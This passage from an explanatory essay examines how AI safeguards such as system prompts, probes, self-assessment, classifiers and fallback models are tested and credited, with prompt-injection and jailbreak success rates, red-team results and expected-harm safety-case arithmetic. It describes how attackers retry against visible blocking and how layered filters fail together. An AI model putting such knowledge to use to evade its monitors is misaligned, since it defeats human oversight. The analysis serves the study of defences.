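The prompt also changed the ranking. Without it, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, and with it Fable 5.1 did about three times better. The comparison of Fable 5.1 with its predecessor is even harder to reduce to one safety score per model, because the new weights produced 74% more harmful responses while the result on claude.ai barely changed. Someone who judges only the weights would report a clear regression, while someone who judges the finished product would report no change.

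The regression may be less serious than it looks. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request and then gave detailed safety advice. The graders were deliberately strict and counted many of these answers as failures. But measurement error is too small to explain the gap, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and their scores without a system prompt differed by only 0.15 percentage points.

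Customers who build on the API don't get the claude.ai prompt, though Anthropic encourages them to write similar protections. In longer conversations that tested child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time without the prompt and 100% of the time with it. Estimates of harm should therefore count the prompt's benefit for claude.ai but not for other companies' products that use the model.

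### Prompt injection and the fallback model

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without probes that inspect incoming material for such instructions. In the browser test, the protected version also had a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Successful attempts without these protections | Successful attempts with them |
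|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% |

The probes stopped about 78% of otherwise successful attempts in both coding tests, but their effect was much smaller when measured by scenario. The stronger attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios without the probes and in 36 with them. The probes would do little to stop an attacker who can try 200 times unnoticed, though Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't.

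The effect of the probes also varied by model. The stronger coding attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts without probes and 15.76% with them, a reduction of only 19%. Sonnet was much more robust than Fable 5.1 without probes and slightly less robust with them. An analyst who applied the reduction measured on one model to the other would therefore rank them incorrectly.

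The cyber and biology classifiers stayed on in the column without the extra protections, so that column does not test the trained model. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable answered itself. The 9.26% published for Fable 5.1 is therefore almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8. The fallback formula gives the same result, apart from rounding, if every success is counted as equally severe: 0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × 9.77% = 9.28%.

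With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the fallback model, and again every successful attack came through it. Fable answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. In the browser test, about 16% of attempts fell back, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attackers therefore succeeded in roughly 12% of the attempts that fell back and 0.9% of the others.

A classifier that Anthropic added to prevent misuse thus made harm from prompt injection more likely. When the classifier sends a coding task to Opus 4.8, a malicious user gets less help with hacking, but an honest user with the same task gets an agent that may be easier to hijack. In the formula, the classifier lowers the term for misuse and can raise the term for prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

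The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in these results ran on the fallback model. That is true of the two coding tests, but eight of the 29 successful browser attacks came in sessions with no fallback. The pattern also doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted the attacks that Opus received, because the classifiers choose which requests to hand over, and those may be the ones with the most dangerous instructions. On a different benchmark, built from a fixed set of known attacks, the two models did about equally well, with 0.06% of attacks succeeding when the fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable did.

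The smaller behavioral audit, which covered about 720 simulated scenarios, found a similar side effect. Fable 5.1 with its fallback scored slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 because the older models used as the fallback agreed to some requests that Mythos would have refused. Those models are also less capable, so their harmful answers would help a criminal less, but Anthropic's audit score mainly reflects how likely a harmful answer is. Mythos had neither the fallback nor the cyber classifiers. It scored slightly higher than Fable for assisting cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the missing classifiers.

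### What the pair isolates

A tester can measure the effect of the safeguards by sending the same prompts to Fable and Mythos and recording which model answered each one. Comparing the harm the two products do in the world would not isolate that effect, because their users differ.

Suppose that a million requests from the public include 1,000 malicious ones, and a million from vetted users include 10. The trained model refuses 90% of malicious requests, and Fable's classifiers stop 95% of the rest without passing them to another model. Fable then gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 harmful answers, and Mythos, which has no classifiers, gives 10 × 0.10 = 1. Incident records would make Mythos look five times safer, although it would give 100 harmful answers if it received the public's million requests. Mythos relies on vetting instead of classifiers to limit harm, and vetting works by reducing the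 number of malicious requests the model receives.

Anthropic also uses a third approach, in which the limits of a product act as the safeguard. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all companies with an enterprise subscription, even if they haven't gone through the verification programs. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review. These customers benefit from Mythos's abilities but can't give it whatever task they like.

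Comparing Fable with Mythos isolates how much safeguards hinder honest users. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks with no cyberattack in them. The two have identical weights, so the gap can't be due to training.

How much harm the safeguards prevent depends on what would have happened without them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that users who complain about the fallback should compare Fable with using Opus all the time, because Mythos was never available to them. He was writing about usefulness, but the choice of baseline also affects estimates of harm. Fable's classifiers prevent a great deal of harm if Anthropic would otherwise have sold Mythos to everyone. If it would have sold only Opus 4.8, the classifiers don't reduce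 the harm that would have happened anyway, but they keep Fable from adding to it. Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 as the baseline when it concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no advantage over that model.

### Probes and self-assessment

Some of these safeguards, such as the probe that screens for cyber topics, are hard to classify as part of the model or part of its deployment. The probe belongs to the deployment because it is a separate program, and deleting it leaves the weights unchanged. But it takes the model's internal activity as input, so a probe built for one model will generally not work on another without retraining, and only someone with access to the weights can build one.

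Self-assessment is harder to assign to either the model or its deployment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate its own conversations. After Claude responds to the user, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the processed conversation is still in memory.

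On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both miss doesn't lower them.

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, self-assessment at these rates would flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, a Chinese-language report by AI寒武纪 (2026), Anthropic deals with this by looking for patterns. Every night the system groups the flags by customer, and staff review accounts with several serious flags in one day. Zhang and colleagues write that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's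 other methods had missed.

Self-assessment does much worse when it is used to block conversations as they happen. AI寒武纪 reports that it would cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, a reduction of about a third. Attackers who are blocked can tell which message caused it and try another, which they can't do when a conversation is flagged silently. The same tool can therefore work well as a monitor and poorly as a classifier. Its detection rates of 78% and 94%, like those of any monitor, don't measure the share of harm it prevents.

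The obvious objection to self-assessment is that Claude is judging itself. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small external classifier is at least isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a jailbreak works on Claude, the same weights then have to recognize it as a jailbreak. This affects any calculation that combines safeguards. If trained refusals fail on 10% of malicious requests and self-assessment misses 22% of misuse, multiplying the two rates gives 2.2% getting past both. The true figure is probably higher, because the requests that get past Claude's refusals are likely to be the ones its self-assessment misses most often. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-checks and independent controls.

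Self-assessment depends on the model's weights. Anthropic trained Claude to do it, first on examples written by Mythos Preview and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Larger models also do it better. AI寒武纪 reports that across four model sizes, the share of misuse detected rose from about 16% in the smallest to 96% in the largest, at the same false-positive rate. But self-assessment can prevent misuse only if the deployment adds the instruction and someone acts on the answer.

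### Where each convention puts the credit

One way to assign credit for these borderline cases is to ask what would remain if another company ran the same weights on its own computers.

| Safeguard | What stays with the weights | What the new host would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The trained tendency to follow safety instructions | The instructions |
| Activation probe | The internal activity that the probe reads | The probe, and a rule for what to do when it triggers |
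| Self-assessment | The trained skill of rating a conversation | The added instruction, and staff to investigate flags |
| Fallback | Nothing | The classifiers and a second model |

The convention that counts only the weights ignores these safeguards, so Fable and Mythos must get identical scores. On Anthropic's test of harmful requests, version 5.1 would score 533 harmful responses per 10,000 prompts under either name. That score leaves out how models differ in how easy they are to make safe. A model is easier to make safe if it follows safety instructions well or rates conversations accurately.

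If everything Anthropic ships with the model counts as part of it, Fable 5.1 on claude.ai gives at most 47 harmful responses per 10,000. This is an upper limit because the test left out the classifiers and monitors. Counting this way can also make a model look worse. In the coding tests, attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8 count against Fable 5.1. That is fair to a customer who bought Fable and had an agent hijacked, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether Fable's training had worked.

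The convention of crediting the deployment with everything outside the weights attributes 486 of those 533 responses to the system prompt. For self-assessment, this convention has to split one safeguard between Claude's skill and the work of Anthropic's staff. There is no neutral way to do this, because the flags would change nothing without the staff, who would have far fewer cases to review without Claude's skill.

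Separate figures avoid the split, but Anthropic has not published the necessary tests for every kind of harm. For harmful requests, the September card gives figures with and without the system prompt. For prompt injection in coding, it has no result for Fable 5.1 with the cyber classifiers off, so readers can't tell from the card how the trained model alone would do on the full set of attacks.

The missing figures matter most where all the safeguards could be lost at once. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups develop biological weapons. It also wrote that the most capable states would have a significant chance of getting access to the model without safeguards if they made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think states were making this a priority.

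## Testing safeguards one at a time and together

Anthropic has published few results comparing Fable with and without its classifiers, but more for the earlier classifiers whose design they build on.

### Claude with and without classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two systems. In both, one classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off partway. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

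The first system was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, no attack answered all ten target questions with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. The researchers then ran a random sample of the attackers' prompts on four configurations:

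| Configuration | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Trained model | About 14% |
| Trained model with the input classifier | 2% |
| Trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The two classifiers stopped about 96% of the harmful answers the trained model would have given, while training the model to refuse had lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 2 percentage points. That small drop doesn't show that trained refusals are nearly useless, because the attackers wrote these prompts for a system that already had refusals and classifiers. They had little reason to ask openly harmful questions, which refusals handle best. Sharma and colleagues suspect that attackers often changed what a question meant to get it through, which would explain why even the helpful-only model gave so few harmful answers.

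The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, so it could not have been used as a product. For the second system, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers, limited them to chemical weapons and adjusted them to refuse less. In a test of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds the classifiers had not been trained on, 86% succeeded against the trained model alone and less than 5% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals increased more for chemistry questions.

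The paper's abstract gives both the 3,000 hours and the 0.38%, but they come from different systems. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which refused far too much. The 0.38% refusal figure is for the usable version, which was tested only with automated tests. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

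Attacks on the trained model succeeded 14% of the time in the first test and 86% in the second. The rates differed mostly because the prompts came from different sources, and the second test used only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model. The classifiers were much more consistent, stopping 96% of the remaining harmful answers in the first test and at least 94% in the second.

One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error. After the classifier flagged an answer, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text). Testing only the classifier's labels would have missed the problem, because the labels were correct.

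### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in the 2025 design, partly because its output classifier evaluated answers without the questions. Their replacement evaluates the two together. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half as many per query. The counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If the new design were no better, attackers would find about four vulnerabilities on average in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer roughly one time in five.

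The comparison also involved two models, because the older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the 2025 study had found that the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Their assumption is reasonable, but they credited the classifier without measuring how much the model contributed.

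The final version has two stages, like Fable's cyber safeguards, and flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The final version needs a fortieth of the computing power of the first replacement, which needed about 50% more than the older design, so it needs about 1/27 as much as the older design.

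Classifiers can also make successful attacks less useful. Cunningham and colleagues asked Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks similar to those that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. In the expected-harm formula, this loss of accuracy lowers severity as well as the number of harmful acts, but it would not appear in a count of successful attacks. The researchers warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

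### Credit depends on the order of measurement

Sharma and colleagues added the classifiers to a model that already refused some requests. They did not report results for a helpful-only model with classifiers, so nobody can calculate from their results how much training would add to a system that already had classifiers. That test could greatly change how much of the protection is credited to training and how much to the classifiers.

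Suppose that 10,000 harmful requests arrive. Trained refusals alone would let 10% through, and so would a classifier alone. If their failures are independent, 1% get past both, which is 100 requests. Together the two safeguards stop 9,900, and the order of counting changes the credit, as it did for model A:

| Order | Credit to trained refusals | Credit to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier first | 900 | 9,000 |
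| Trained refusals first | 9,000 | 900 |
| Average of both orders | 4,950 | 4,950 |

The average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way of dividing what a group achieves among its members. With more safeguards, the analyst averages each one's contribution over every possible order. The shares add up to the total, and a safeguard that never changes the result has a share of zero.

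The Shapley value is useful if someone insists on a single share for each safeguard, but no decision about this system changes the harm by the classifier's share of 4,950 requests. A developer is most likely to ask how many more requests would get through if only the classifier were switched off, which is 900, or how many the classifier would stop if the trained refusals had already failed, perhaps because a customer had trained them away, which is 9,000.

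A developer could also manipulate the shares by installing a second copy of the classifier. The copy makes the same mistakes as the original, so 100 requests still get through. But when the shares are averaged over the six possible orders, each classifier now gets 3,150 and the trained refusals get 3,600. The classifiers' combined share is therefore 6,300, up from 4,950 with one classifier.

The calculation also requires a lot of testing, because it needs a result for every combination of safeguards being on or off. Two safeguards have four combinations, three have eight, and seven have 128. For most purposes it is better to publish results for the combinations that someone might run, including those that would remain after a likely failure.

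### When safeguards fail on the same requests

The figure of 100 assumed that a request that gets past the refusals is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier. For two safeguards that see the same requests, the share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of requests that each safeguard lets through alone, and r is the correlation between their failures. When r is 0, the second term is zero, and the share that gets past both safeguards is p₁ × p₂. With both shares at 10% and r at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 550 requests out of 10,000. This is more than five times the 100 requests expected if the failures were independent.

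This affects b, the term in the expected-harm formula for the share of the trained model's harmful acts that outside safeguards stop. The classifier still catches 90% of all harmful requests. But of the 1,000 that get past the refusals, it now catches only 450, so b is 45%. A developer who measured 90% on a general set of harmful requests and used that figure for b would greatly underestimate the harm.

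Failures can be correlated even if the safeguards work in different ways, because some requests are harder for every safeguard to catch. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 requests are easy to catch and each safeguard misses 5% of them, while the other 1,000 are hard and each safeguard misses 55%. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, about 325 requests get past both.

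The correlation can be hard to interpret when one safeguard is much better than the other. If one misses 10% of requests and the other 1%, r cannot exceed about 0.30, and at that value the first safeguard misses every request the second misses. Reporting how many requests got past both is clearer.

### Seven safeguards on two older models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried to measure these correlations. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with little refusal training, and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more often. The safeguards were a guard classifier, two probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of a request and follows the majority. In three separate runs, automated attackers tried to get harmful answers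 to 100 requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three different measurements:

- Whether the same harmful requests can succeed against each safeguard when the attacker tailors the wording to each one.
- Whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt. The formula above needs this measurement.
- How often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards running together, which is what someone deploying them needs to know.

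On the first measurement, correlations between safeguards other than the guard classifier ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this apparent overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, as in the example of easy and hard requests, rather than from a weakness the safeguards shared. Even two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no added safeguards had a correlation of 0.62.

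The second measurement produced a correlation of exactly 1 between one of the text filters and one of the probes because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed along whatever Vicuna answered. A tester who left out the run with no safeguards could easily mistake this result for evidence that two working safeguards miss the same subtle attacks.

Which safeguard helped most on Vicuna depended on the attacker:

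| Share of attempts that succeeded | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 74% | 22% |
| With the guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| With the system prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard classifier cut the first attacker's success by about 96% and the second's by about 13%. The system prompt made no clear difference to the first attacker but cut the second's success by about two-thirds. The second attacker was much weaker to begin with because it tried about a thirtieth as many prompts, so its 19% success rate against the guard classifier is not comparable to the first attacker's 74%. For the same reason, the second attacker's 81% failure rate against the guard classifier is not very reassuring, since 78% of its attempts failed without the classifier.

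With all seven safeguards running, the first attacker succeeded on 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%). The estimate from single tests, which counts only requests that succeeded against every safeguard separately, was 5 (1.7%). That difference is too small to mean anything. Without the guard classifier, the other six let through 57% of attempts, clearly more than the 47% estimated from single tests. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so adding the other five helped a little.

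Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance variation in the attacks probably explains a good part of it. Their figures for Vicuna with no added safeguards allow a check. If two runs each succeed on 74% of requests with a correlation of 0.62, the formula gives 67% for requests that succeed both times. Combining two separate runs therefore lowers the estimate by 7 points even with no safeguards to interact. The gaps for the four pairs of safeguards they tested together were 7 to 9 points. Whichever explanation is right, separate tests made the combinations look safer than they were.

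The evidence that safeguards interact is stronger for harmless prompts, which no attacker had optimized. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. Together, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the seven together refused 398.

These percentages should not be applied to current products, because both models are small and old, the tests used single prompts, and many of the safeguards were simple. Even switching from Vicuna to Llama-2 changed the results. The first attacker succeeded on only 15% of attempts against Llama-2 alone. With all seven safeguards added, it succeeded on none of 300, but the system also refused every harmless prompt in the test. The six safeguards other than the guard classifier together let through 6.3% of attempts, compared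 with the 1.3% rate predicted from testing each one alone.

The lesson about attackers is more likely to carry over. One of the probes on Vicuna blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 300 that an attacker had adapted to it. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, so the two work better together. They tested this on a fixed set of jailbreaks, so the result is weaker evidence than the 1,700 hours people spent attacking the finished system.

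### Why a better safeguard score may not mean a safer deployment

Developers increasingly combine trained refusals with several filters and monitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer choosing another filter will usually compare scores from tests of each filter alone, but the filter with the worse score can be the better choice if the other tends to fail on the same inputs as the existing safeguards.

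Suppose that trained refusals let through 1,000 of 10,000 harmful requests, and the developer can add one of two classifiers. Classifier X misses 500 of the 10,000 and classifier Y misses 1,000, so X scores 95% on a benchmark and Y scores 90%. But if 400 of X's misses are among the requests that get past the refusals, and only 100 of Y's are, the deployment gives 400 harmful answers with X and 100 with Y. The developer needs to test the classifiers on requests that the trained model has already failed to refuse.

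Testing only the trained model can cause the opposite error. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports that nearly every jailbreak technique tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, so earlier studies may have overestimated how well those techniques work in practice. But a company doesn't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, and if it runs all of them, it also gets all their false alarms.

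A safeguard can pass a test because of blocking done by another company. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested safeguards for biology assistants, and two setups built on an Opus model appeared to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. When the researchers broke down the result, the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 points, and the two added safeguards for −4.3 and 0. Someone who relied on that test and used either safeguard with another provider's model might have had almost no protection. The safeguard that added 0 points may have had nothing left to block, so a tester would have to run it without the provider's blocking to find out whether it works.

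A perfect score can also depend on a condition that the deployment doesn't meet. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a defense for AI agents that uses the platform's records of events to decide what to allow. No attacks succeeded when the records were intact, but 8.8% did when 10% of the recorded confirmations were forged. A company whose records are easy to forge should use the second figure.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose evaluating the whole deployment policy, meaning the rules for when a system answers, checks its work, asks a person or declines. They subtract the costs of computing, human review and ordinary failures from the value of the work done. They set a maximum probability for harms too serious to price, such as a severe clinical error, instead of including those harms in the total. This avoids the need for a common unit of harm, but someone still has to choose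 the maximum.

Their approach also covers failures that a classifier benchmark would miss. A system near its computing limit may switch off a checking step when traffic is heavy, and a long queue for human review can make the system too slow to use. A more accurate classifier that needs more computing power could therefore protect fewer requests on a busy day than one that needs less and is always on.

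## A safety case that turns safeguard tests into an expected-harm figure

The harm a release is likely to cause depends on more than how often its safeguards block dangerous requests. If they let through one dangerous request in a hundred, the harm also depends on how many answers an attacker needs and how long the attacker will keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use safeguard tests to estimate expected harm.

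A safety case is a document in which an organization argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted it too. Because the setting is part of the definition, a safety case is about a deployed system.

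The top claim in the example is that, given its safeguards, an AI assistant does not raise expected large-scale harm above a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or dollars per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise harm that much only by helping novices along one specific pathway, such as writing a computer virus. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
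- If the safeguards stay on and the developer follows its procedures, harm through that pathway stays below T.
- The safeguards do stay on and keep working.

Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

The developer first pays a red team to try to get past its safeguards and obtain answers to a fixed set of harmful requests. It records how many answers the testers have obtained after each hour of work. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer). Combining the testers' records gives E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards on r requests. The red team attacks refusals and classifiers together, so E(r) already reflects any failures the two share.

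An "uplift model" then converts this time into harm. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define it. For any scenario, the expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. The distribution f(t) describes how much time people will spend before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The calculation has five steps:

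1. Experts estimate p(t) for a world in which the developer has not released the assistant.
2. They estimate it again for a world with the helpful-only assistant, using tests of what the model can do.
3. The developer shifts the helpful-only curve to the right. If a novice would have needed r requests over r/Q days to reach some chance of success, where Q is requests per day, the same chance now takes r/Q + E(r) days.
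4. Combining the shifted curve with f(t) gives the expected harm with safeguards.
5. Subtracting the harm without the assistant gives the uplift, which the developer compares with T.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Each year 100 novices make a serious attempt, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. With the helpful-only assistant, the chance of success is zero for the first half month and then rises by 2 percentage points per month. A novice makes one request a day, and the red team finds that evading the safeguards takes two extra days per request. The work therefore takes three times as long, so a novice who faces the safeguards gets as far in three months as they would in one month with the helpful-only assistant.

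| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance with helpful-only assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10 | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| **Expected harm per year** | | **350 units** | **3,200 units** | **600 units** |

The uplift is 600 − 350 = 250 units a year. If T is 300, the developer can release the assistant.

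Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the harm. But entering a higher number doesn't always have that effect. The model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, although an assistant that makes an attack easier may tempt more people to try one. Suppose it doubles the attempts from 100 to 200. Entering 200 for both cases also doubles the harm without the assistant, from 350 to 700, so the uplift comes out at 1,200 − 700 = 500. The correct figure is 1,200 − 350 = 850.

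The uplift model lets only the chance of success vary, and evidence on cyberattacks suggests that this limitation matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents tentative models of nine attack scenarios, and in seven of them current AI increased the estimated risk. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and no single factor dominated.

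Very strong safeguards cause a different problem. If evading them took a hundred days per request, the shifted curve would be almost flat at zero, and the assistant's estimated uplift would be negative, as if it prevented attacks by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers might waste months this way, but most would presumably go back to their old tools. A cautious developer should therefore never set the estimated chance of success with safeguards below the chance with no assistant.

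### Trained refusals count as safeguards

Clymer and colleagues define the "pre-mitigation" assistant as a helpful-only model, so their list of safeguards includes refusal training as well as classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and daily patching. In the example, the safeguards remove 2,600 units (3,200 − 600), partly through refusal training.

Suppose that refusals alone would add one day per request. The trained model without the other safeguards would then cause 1,100 units of harm. Counted first, the refusals remove 2,100 units, and the other safeguards remove another 500. A developer that started from the trained model would report that its safeguards prevent 500 units, while one that followed Clymer and colleagues would report 2,600 for the same product. The safety case doesn't need the 1,100 figure, because its claim is only about the deployed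 system.

This accounting doesn't count removing dangerous material from the training data as a safeguard. Even the helpful-only model may then be less able to help someone cause harm, which would lower the starting figure of 3,200. The developer may therefore report a smaller reduction from safeguards than a competitor that didn't filter its data, even though the developer's product is safer.

Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism, that AI safety cases in general focus too much on the decision to release. They argue that a plane is safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. They want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, including the choice of training methods. Clymer and colleagues do cover the period after release, but their argument starts with a finished model.

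Patching also keeps changing the trained model. The hypothetical developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data of both the assistant and the classifiers, and updates them every 24 hours. A month after release, the weights differ slightly from the ones the red team first tested.

### Account bans and identity checks

The developer tests bans separately because banning testers during the main test would give them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. In the main test, the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To work out how much time to add, it has another red team try to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally use, such as buying a stolen identity.

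In the example, suppose that getting a new account takes 10 days and that a novice loses one account for every 20 requests. Bans then account for half a day of the two extra days per request. If anyone could open a new account in a minute, evasion would take a day and a half per request. Expected harm would rise from 600 to 800 units, and the uplift would rise from 250 to 450, above the threshold of 300. The bans and the identity checks jointly prevent those 200 units of harm, because neither adds much time without the other.

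Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun identity checks of this kind, asking some users for government-issued identification. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards, according to its help page *Identity verification*. In the uplift model, the effect of such rules depends on how long a determined person needs to get around them.

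*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on harm and calculates how far access restrictions would have to reduce exposure. It considers models that can carry out a complete network intrusion in a test environment. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, developers would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were available to the public. The inputs are the researchers' illustrative guesses, so the percentage could be far off. The researchers also stress that the calculation only sets a target. Checking whether a developer meets it would require an audit of how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often attackers evade monitoring and how often they take over other customers' accounts.

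### Rate limits and rare failures

Rate limits are not on Clymer and colleagues' list, but their model could include them. A limit of 50 requests a day would not slow a novice who makes one request a day, but it could greatly slow the search for a jailbreak, which often takes many automated attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute sending thousands of automated prompts to a system until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. At 50 a day, 5,000 prompts would take 100 days from one account but 10 days from ten accounts, so a rate limit also relies on identity checks.

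Rate limits also reduce harm from failures that nobody is trying to cause. If each try has a probability p of a harmful result, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a one-in-a-million probability, p, of a harmful result, a million tries give a 63% chance of at least one. Cutting the number of tries, n, to 100,000 lowers that chance to about 10%. The model's p is unchanged, so the reduction comes entirely from having fewer tries. Expected harm depends on the average number of harmful results, np, which falls from 1 to 0.1. The limit helps only if users don't make the other 900,000 tries later, which would bring the total chance back up to 63%.

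Measuring such a small p directly would take millions of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, so harmful answers became common enough to study. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. This method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as ordinary repeated sampling to produce matching results.

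The researchers applied the method to small open models that had trained refusals but no classifiers. They also had another AI model reword each request 25 times, without trying to create jailbreaks. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated these probabilities of a harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.93 in a million | 19% |
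| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 in a million | 45% |

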